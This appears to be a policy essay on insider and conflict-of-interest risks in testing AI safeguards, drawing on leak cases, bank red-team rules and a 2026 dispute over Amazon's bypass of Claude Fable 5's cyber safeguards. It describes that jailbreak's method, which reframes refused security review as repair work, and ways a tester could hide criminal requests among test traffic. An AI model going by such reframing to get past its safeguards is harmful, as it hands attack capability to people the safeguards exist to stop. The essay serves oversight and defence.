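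Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal Gain* (2022) describes how a HackerOne customer became suspicious on June 22, when it received an anonymous and rather threatening message about a flaw it already knew about. HackerOne checked who had opened the reports in question and found that only one employee had opened them all. It cut off that person's access within 24 hours, and payment records later confirmed the link. HackerOne fired the employee on June 30 and said it would decide whether to refer the matter for prosecution. A Twitter account using the message sender's false name had called HackerOne's accusations baseless.

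| Insider | Who alerted the employer | Time from first misuse to the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | The FBI | About 30 months |
| Martino | The Justice Department | About 24 months |
| HackerOne employee | A customer | Less than 3 months |

All three employers learned of the problem from someone outside. HackerOne was quickest, partly because its employee tried to sell the flaws to companies that already had the reports. If a tester sells a jailbreak to a criminal, the developer may never find out this way.

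### What banks require of their testers

Banks must trust outside testers a great deal, because the testers attack systems that customers are using. The European Central Bank's framework for such tests is TIBER-EU, and the Bank of England's is CBEST. In a TIBER-EU test, one team studies who might attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers and tries to reach agreed targets.

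The 2018 TIBER-EU rules, as summarised by the legal news service Mondaq, called for the leader of the first team to have at least five years' experience and to provide three references and a background check. The framework has set similar requirements for the red team's manager. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) is the current version of these rules. CBEST uses firms accredited by CREST, a British industry body.

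Only a few people at the bank know that a test is happening. CREST's guidance for a similar test calls them the control group and lets the bank order a temporary halt if a system might be damaged. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024), written for a sister scheme of CBEST, postpones one review until after the attack so that other staff don't guess that a test is under way.

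The US military also certifies its red teams. The NSA certifies them and US Cyber Command accredits them to work on military networks.

| Control | What it helps to prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| References and background checks | Hiring someone incompetent or with a known record | Hiring someone whose crimes nobody has noticed |
| Certifying a team | Careless or unskilled testing | A skilled member's betrayal |
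| A small control group | Leaks by the host's staff about the test | Leaks by the testers |
| Keeping the test secret from other staff | Special preparations that would make the bank look safer than it is | Misuse of what the test finds |
| The power to halt a test | Further damage to a live system | Use of what testers have already learned |
| Destroying test data afterwards | Theft of the testers' files | Use of hidden copies or of memory |

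References from past clients are weaker evidence than they seem. Martino's clients didn't know that he had betrayed them, so some might have recommended him in 2024. He had also worked for respected companies, including the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

Testers come away from a successful test knowing how to attack the system. Professional Security quotes a critic of CBEST who says that 13 tests identified 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. The critic's complaint was that such tests describe a bank's defences only at one moment. But if the bank is slow to fix the weaknesses, its testers will know many tactics that still work.

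Secrecy can also make it harder to supervise the testers. Suppose a red team breaks into a system that isn't on the agreed list and copies something for its own use. The bank's security staff may notice and raise the alarm, but the control group could easily assume the intrusion is part of the test and tell the staff to ignore it. The control group should therefore check each intrusion against the red team's records before dismissing an alarm.

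AI developers have a similar problem with test accounts. A safeguard test consists mostly of requests that would get an ordinary customer banned, so a tester could hide a few requests made on a criminal's behalf among thousands of legitimate ones. If the developer exempts test accounts from monitoring, nobody will look for the hidden requests.

### Watching testers at work

An AI developer can watch its testers more closely than a software company can. Software testers often work on their own copy, so the company sees only what they choose to report. But when an AI developer hosts the model, every request passes through its servers, so it can search the transcripts for successful jailbreaks and compare them with the tester's report. This is the best defence against a tester who reports minor flaws and withholds the most serious one.

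A careful tester could still avoid leaving a transcript of the best jailbreak by developing it on a downloaded model, or by stopping once they were fairly sure it would work. Some testers may also object to being watched. A government agency may not want a company to record its methods, and an independent firm may worry that the company will see its results early and prepare a rebuttal. One compromise is to store the transcripts where neither side can open them alone, and to read them only if there is reason for suspicion.

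HackerOne's success also depended on its employees reading different reports. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each open a random 20% of all reports. If one report leaks, about 20 people will have opened it. If three leak, the company can expect fewer than one innocent person to have opened them all. After seven leaks, the chance that any innocent person opened them all is about 0.1%. If everyone reads every report, the access log can't help identify the leaker, however many reports leak. Dividing a safeguard among teams therefore makes leaks easier to trace, as well as limiting what each tester knows.

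Testers' managers need supervision too. Williams could read the logs that might have exposed him, and he oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. An AI developer or testing firm should keep its access logs where these managers can't change them, and have someone without access to the jailbreaks investigate any leak. The clearing house for jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would need this separation most.

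### Tracing a leak with marked copies

A developer can also give each tester a slightly different version of the same document, so that a leaked copy points to its owner. Suppose eight testers receive a description of a safeguard. The developer picks three unimportant details, such as the date of an internal test, the order of two items in a list, and the name of a file. It writes two versions of each, A and B. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so each tester can have a different one:

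| Tester | Date | Order | File name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | B |
| 5 | B | A | A |
| 6 | B | A | B |
| 7 | B | B | A |
| 8 | B | B | B |

If a leaked copy has date B, order A and file name B, it came from tester 6. If the leak includes only the date and the order, it could have come from tester 5 or 6.

Two dishonest testers could defeat this by comparing their copies. Testers 1 and 4 would see that the order and the file name differ. They could then publish a copy with date A, order A and file name B, and the developer would blame tester 2.

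More details make this much harder. Suppose the document has 20 such details and the developer chooses each tester's versions at random. Two testers' copies will agree on about ten of them, and the pair can't identify those ten as marks by comparing copies. An innocent tester has one chance in 1,024 of matching all ten, so the chance that at least one of six innocent testers would match is about 0.6%.

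But marks like these identify a document, and testers can leak what they know without leaking one. Williams stripped identifying marks from the code he sold, and a tester who describes a jailbreak from memory will leave out dates and file names without trying. The developer could instead vary a detail that an adversary needs, such as a classifier's threshold, but then most testers would be working with false information.

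A better method might be to add a different invented attack to each tester's list of known vulnerabilities. Each invented attack wouldn't work and would be too odd for anyone to think of independently. If someone later tried one on the public service, the developer would know whose list had leaked. This method would fail for models that people run on their own machines, because the developer can't see what they try.

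Even a perfect identifying mark shows only whose copy leaked. Someone may have stolen the copy, or the law may have required the tester to hand it over. Trenchant's mistaken dismissal of an employee is a good reason to investigate a match before blaming the tester.

### Contracts and criminal law

Once a test is over, the developer can no longer watch the tester and has to rely on promises and the law. These are the weakest protection, even within one country, because they usually take effect only after the harm is done. A non-disclosure agreement lets the developer sue a tester who talks, if it finds out. An agreement not to work for a competitor would stop the tester from taking their knowledge there, but California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, refuses to enforce most such agreements against employees.

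Damages may not cover the loss either. Williams estimated that just two of the stolen tools were worth about $35 million, and the court ordered him to pay less than a third of that. A bounty hunter with little money could pay much less.

The threat of prison is more serious. Insurance Journal notes that each charge against Williams carried up to ten years. But he had copied files, which gave prosecutors something definite to prove. Proving theft would be harder if a tester had remembered an idea and explained it in their own words.

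All of this gets much weaker across borders. The United States could punish Williams because he lived in Washington and owned a house and bank accounts that it could seize. The Russian broker was out of reach, so the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, CyberScoop reported. By then, a broker in South Korea was using some of the code, and no American court could get it back. Williams's sentence includes three years of supervision after prison, but he will probably be deported to Australia, where American officials could hardly supervise him.

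A tester who never enters the developer's country risks even less. Russia and China don't extradite their own citizens, and a government that receives a valuable jailbreak has no reason to prosecute the person who supplied it. The developer could do little except refuse to work with that tester again. So it should assume that it can't enforce a contract with a tester in a rival country, and decide what to show the tester on that basis.

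### Whether security clearance solves the problem

Some people would say that only people with a security clearance should test the most important safeguards. Before granting a clearance, a government investigates a person's history, finances and foreign connections. This can help. Court records suggest that Martino was already involved in crime when DigitalMint hired him in 2022, and the company's background check missed it, but a government investigation might have found it.

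But a clearance is mostly a judgement about past conduct. Williams had served in the Australian air force reserves and worked for years at an intelligence agency that almost certainly vetted him thoroughly, then helped run a company cleared for American defence work. He told the court that he had been under financial strain and that depression and burnout had impaired his judgement, though he accepted that they had not caused his crimes. His wife said he began to change around 2020. Prosecutors blamed greed, noting that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years of the thefts. On either account, a check at the start of his career would have found nothing. Later checks might have revealed his spending, but he earned over $775,000 in 2024 and could buy expensive watches without looking suspicious.

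Requiring clearance would also exclude many of the best testers. Only four of the 339 people in Anthropic's public challenge got answers to all eight questions. If each of the four had a 10% chance of holding a clearance, the chance that none did would be about 66%, so a challenge limited to cleared people would probably have made the classifiers look unbeatable. Most clearances are also closed to foreigners. A similar rule would have excluded the two Belgians who designed the cipher that became AES, and the researcher from a Vietnamese military company who demonstrated the SharePoint flaw.

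Another drawback is that people with clearances often have ties to agencies that exploit flaws. A clearance makes a tester less likely to sell a jailbreak to criminals, but it doesn't protect against a government that wants to keep the jailbreak for itself. A foreign developer might reasonably be wary of a tester with an American clearance.

Clearance still makes sense for testers who need classified information, for example about nuclear weapons, and for the few who see how a whole safeguard works internally. It makes little sense for testers with ordinary accounts, since they learn little that a customer couldn't.

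### How often testers turn

We can't tell from the cases of Williams, Martino and the HackerOne employee how often people abuse their access, because those cases don't include people with similar access who stayed loyal or were never caught. CyberScoop calls Martino's case extreme and rare but gives no rate.

A developer can't learn much from its own experience either. Even if Anthropic knew that none of the 183 people in its early bounty programme had misused what they learned, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 3/183, or 1.6%, by a standard statistical rule. In the earlier table of break-even rates, a developer that fixed only 5% of reported flaws needed a rate below 0.3% in the worst case. Showing that would take about 1,000 testers with no misuse among them. Trenchant and DigitalMint took two years or more to learn of their losses, so the developer would also have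 to wait a long time before counting a tester as loyal.

A developer that fixes nearly everything its testers report doesn't need this evidence, so hiring more engineers to repair safeguards may protect it better than investigating its testers more thoroughly.

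## Testing firms with another stake in the result

A testing firm has a conflict of interest when its other business gives it more to gain from one test result than from another. Even a firm that employs only honest people and keeps every promise can have one, so a conflict of interest isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

A firm has an interest in a pass if it helped build the safeguard or hopes the developer will hire it again. A competitor of the developer has an interest in a failure. These interests require different precautions because a failure is much easier to check than a pass. The developer can check a reported jailbreak by trying it, but if a tester reports that it found nothing, someone else has to repeat the whole test to check.

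Suppose that half of all safeguards have a serious flaw and that a neutral tester reports such a flaw 80% of the time. If this tester passes a safeguard, the chance that it has a serious flaw is about 17%. A tester who wants the safeguard to pass may look less hard or play down what it finds, and so report only 40% of serious flaws. A pass from this tester leaves the chance at about 38%, even though the two reports could look identical.

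A tester that wants a safeguard to fail will at least look hard for flaws. The teams in the AES competition had a strong incentive to break one another's ciphers, which made the winning cipher more trustworthy. Such a tester is more likely to exaggerate a flaw than to miss one, so someone neutral has to judge how serious its findings are.

### Mock attacks on American nuclear sites

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons. In June 2003 its guards, who worked for the security company Wackenhut, defended it against mock attackers in four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would clearly lose at least two, but they won all four. The site's federal manager became suspicious, and the Energy Department's inspector general investigated.

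The inspector general reported in January 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the exercise, which made the results unreliable. Guards also told the investigators about similar cheating going back to the 1980s, including learning in advance which building the attackers would target and tampering with the laser equipment that registers hits.

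The manager could spot the problem only by comparing the result with a prediction. An overseer of AI testing could similarly check whether a tester reports a flaw that the overseer already knows about. In a close parallel to the Y-12 case, an AI developer that sees a tester's questions beforehand can train its classifier to block those particular questions, and then pass the test without making its system much safer.

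Later in 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the owners of nuclear power plants, chose Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for exercises run by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Wackenhut guarded nearly half of the country's nuclear power plants, so its attackers would often face its own guards, and the company might lose a contract if those guards lost badly. A permanent, trained team would probably attack better than the makeshift ones that plants had used before, but skilled attackers can still go easy on the defenders.

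The commission kept Wackenhut but tried to limit its conflict of interest. It set standards for the attackers, kept control of the scenarios and the scoring, and barred guards from attacking the plant where they worked. In 2005 Congress required an exercise at each plant at least every three years and told the commission to reduce such conflicts. Barring guards from attacking their own plant stops them from sparing their friends, but a guard from another Wackenhut plant still works for the same company as the defenders. The commission's control of the scoring protects the test better because it gives the company less say in what counts as a loss.

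In 2012, after three peace activists broke into Y-12, a federal inspector found a copy of a written test for the guards, with the answers, in one of their patrol vehicles. The guard contractor was the same business as in 2003, under a new name. The 2003 cheating had been investigated, but the company could still lose its contract if its guards did badly.

### Amazon's interests in Claude Fable 5

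In June 2026 a company with interests on both sides found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government restricted the model within days. Amazon had at least five relevant roles:

| Amazon's role | What it had at stake |
|---|---|
| Investor in Anthropic | Loses if Anthropic does badly |
| Seller of Anthropic's models | Loses sales if a model is withdrawn |
| Supplier of Anthropic's computing | Loses business if Anthropic shrinks |
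| Developer of its own models | May gain customers if a rival's model fails |
| Host of other companies' computer systems | Suffers if criminals get a powerful hacking tool |

Amazon has invested $13 billion or more in Anthropic since 2023, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), announced that its customers could use Fable 5 through its Bedrock service, which also offers Amazon's own models. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips (The Decoder, *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*).

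Together, these interests don't clearly favour either result. Amazon's investment and sales gave it good reason to want Fable 5 to succeed, and the shutdown took away a product it had just begun to sell.

### From the launch to the export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Amazon and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models for defence.

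| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By June 11 | Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source close to the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the export control order |
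| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models were offline |
| June 26 | The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned |

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. According to their sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy mentioned it to the White House during a call arranged to discuss something else. Officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other developers' models were also a concern.

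Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials that evening to share a report. It also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Both accounts may be true, since a company could follow its chief executive's remark with a written report.

The order barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national without permission, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone's access to both models. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

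Nothing published shows that Amazon acted in bad faith. It notified Anthropic, and Jassy's warning covered the whole industry, including models that compete with Anthropic's. Nolan (2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, but it is unclear whether anyone asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

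Amazon also helped with the repair. Its red team worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by its security chief Amy Herzog. A company trying to damage a rival would have had little reason to help it recover, though this doesn't settle anyone's motives in June.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on June 13, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. He introduced it as "what I believe to be true". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks denied any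 connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, such as the one with the Pentagon.

An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The source close to Anthropic said the 1 p.m. call included no details of the threat, and told Nolan there had been no earlier warning of a threat. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the order didn't explain the security concern.

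The two sides disagree more about how much warning and evidence Anthropic had than about what it did. By the account from Anthropic's side, the company had 90 minutes from 1 p.m., and the models were still running when the order arrived more than four hours later. In the meantime, it argued that the bypass was minor. It is fair to say that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily. "Refused to fix" is harder to justify, because the eventual fix was a new classifier that came out of more than two weeks of work with the government, and nobody could have trained and tested it in an afternoon.

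Anthropic also objected to the government's standard. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's report, and she describes the researchers' work in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they presented the task as repair work. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works.

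Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She said a model has to find flaws in order to repair them, so blocking the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. She also pointed out that American export controls couldn't reach other models, including some that anyone can download.

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that three less capable ones, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had worked only for requests within its safety margin, which were probably harmless.

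These results are good evidence that Amazon's researchers hadn't obtained anything that attackers lacked. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in them, and it chose Moussouris as reviewer. She said she wasn't being paid, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). Her experience is hard to dispute, since she helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But some officials rejected her as a judge. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, cites a source who told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether Kimi K2.7 can find a flaw, but officials would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer chosen by both sides.

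About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their opinion is useful evidence about whether defenders needed the model, but much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

The government's best argument was that the bypass might unlock more than the researchers had shown. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The researchers got past them within two days, and someone with more time might have got further with the same method. Sacks argued that a bypass of a cyberweapon's safeguards could hardly be minor. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer this argument, because it covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Testers would also have had to try the method on tasks that only Mythos 5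 could do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities, but it hasn't described how hard anyone tried to find them.

Anthropic's new classifier nearly always blocks the technique, so Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could stop it. But it also raises more false alarms, as she had predicted. After the model came back, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

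### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to settle how serious the bypass was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

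- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

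The sum of the scores determines the level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may later raise a level, for instance if no repair will be available soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others, but they may not lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of Anthropic's ratings. A public prompt that switches off a model's caution across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in the program Log4j, would have been serious before the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would be CJS-0 now because every scanner can detect it. The same behaviour can therefore become less serious as other tools improve.

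Amazon's finding came before the scale but is still a useful illustration. Anthropic sets the maximum for capability gain at four, and the table assumes the same maximum for the other axes. The right-hand column gives scores that a more worried assessor might defend.

| Axis | On Anthropic's evidence | On a more worried view | Reason for the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | The method might unlock more than the report showed |
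| Breadth | Not scored | 2 | It worked on several flaws, but only one led to an exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | 2 | The requests were simple, but people had to do several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 3 | Researchers found it within two days, but nobody had published it |
| Result | CJS-0 | 8 out of 16 | |

A difference of one point on capability gain moves the finding from the bottom of the scale to about the middle, and it can move other findings further. A jailbreak with full marks on the other three axes would score 13 with a capability gain of one, but CJS-0 with a gain of zero. The rule is sensible because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm. But it also means that the rating depends almost entirely on which tools count as already available and how thoroughly someone has explored what the jailbreak can do.

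The developer has an interest in both those judgements, since a long list of rival tools and a short investigation both keep the score down. Anthropic also published the scale just after a dispute in which its main argument was that weaker models could do the same. This is a reason for other people to check the rule, though it doesn't make the rule wrong. The partners also develop or sell models, so they would all benefit from a lenient scale, even if they would be happy to see a competitor's jailbreak score highly.

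The draft scale could also weaken the case made by Anthropic's defenders. Moussouris argued that the bypass was harmless partly because nobody could remove the behaviour without harming defence. On the scale, however, a weakness that exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to patch is a reason to raise the level.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but don't want developers to have the final say, so they propose that an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overrules the expert, its leaders should have to sign the decision, and it should appear in published statistics. Such appeals would mainly help testers who think a developer has scored their jailbreak too low. In June the developer was the one with the complaint, so both sides would need the right to appeal.

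Published ratings will need careful reading in any case. In a later document on Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" is the top level of the scale, this statement does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below.

### Whether rules set beforehand would have helped

Amazon could already share information about AI threats with Anthropic through a system set up by the Frontier Model Forum, to which both belong, and in any case it told Anthropic directly. The weak point was how the warning reached the government. It went from a chief executive to a cabinet secretary, and neither was in a position to run the same requests on GPT-5.5 and compare the results.

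CAISI, the government's own testing body, could have done so. Anthropic had checked the finding against other models by the evening of June 12, so a neutral tester with the same report could probably have made a first comparison within a day or two. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, proposes a permanent process of this kind. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and judge its severity. Depending on the result, the response could range from an ordinary patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

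CNAS's own severity test also has four axes, but they are different. They cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could reproduce it, and whether it works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The last axis, depth, would have been useful for assessing Amazon's finding, which relied on people to do several steps between the model's answers. CNAS's outline also does not stop the scoring when other models can do the same, so a dispute about the baseline would have mattered less.

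There is some evidence that how a finding reaches the government affects its response. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported at the launch that Britain's AISI had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but AISI's was still a substantial result from skilled testers, and the government didn't block the launch. AISI found its jailbreak in tests arranged with the developer, whereas senior officials heard about Amazon's finding from a chief executive after the model's public release. The findings may also have differed in ways that neither side has published.

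But a voluntary severity scale would not have removed the government's other reasons for acting, or stopped the Commerce Department from acting on them. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before the launch. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group of using the bypass, though it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

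The way the dispute ended suggests the bypass did matter to the government. Sacks had said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the bypass, and the government lifted them after Anthropic trained the new classifier. Anthropic had also promised officials more access and information by then, so it is hard to tell how much the repair influenced the decision. Rules agreed beforehand would probably have prevented the 90-minute ultimatum and made a complete shutdown less likely. They might not have prevented every restriction, especially on Mythos 5.

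The rules would have to cover the first few days, while the severity is still in dispute. Under its new policy, Anthropic will start temporary measures as soon as someone confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, but it would have scored Amazon's finding too low for this to apply. A better rule would require a quick, crude measure whenever a credible tester and the developer disagree about severity. For instance, Anthropic could have widened the safety margin to cover the disputed kind of request and let its older model, Opus 4.8, answer those requests while CAISI reproduced the bypass. This would have annoyed some programmers for a few days, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

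CNAS's choice of assessors needs some care because the NSA had reportedly argued for controls before Amazon found anything. An agency that has already taken a position can contribute evidence, but someone else should decide the score. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so its judgement would be more convincing if a second team, chosen with the developer's agreement, got the same result.

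Testers with another stake in the result should declare it before they start. Amazon could have done this easily, because its investment and its competing models were already public. Such firms should still be allowed to test and to talk to the government. Amazon found something that earlier testers had either missed or not treated as urgent in thousands of hours of work, and a developer could hide a real danger if its contract kept testers from warning officials. Requiring testers to send the same written evidence to the developer, CAISI and any other official they contact would be enough to prevent a dispute over evidence that one side has only heard about by telephone.

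The shutdown may also discourage the next firm from reporting. An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's employees joked that their company had "snitched". An investor that finds a minor flaw now knows that mentioning it to an official could take one of its own products off the market for more than two weeks.
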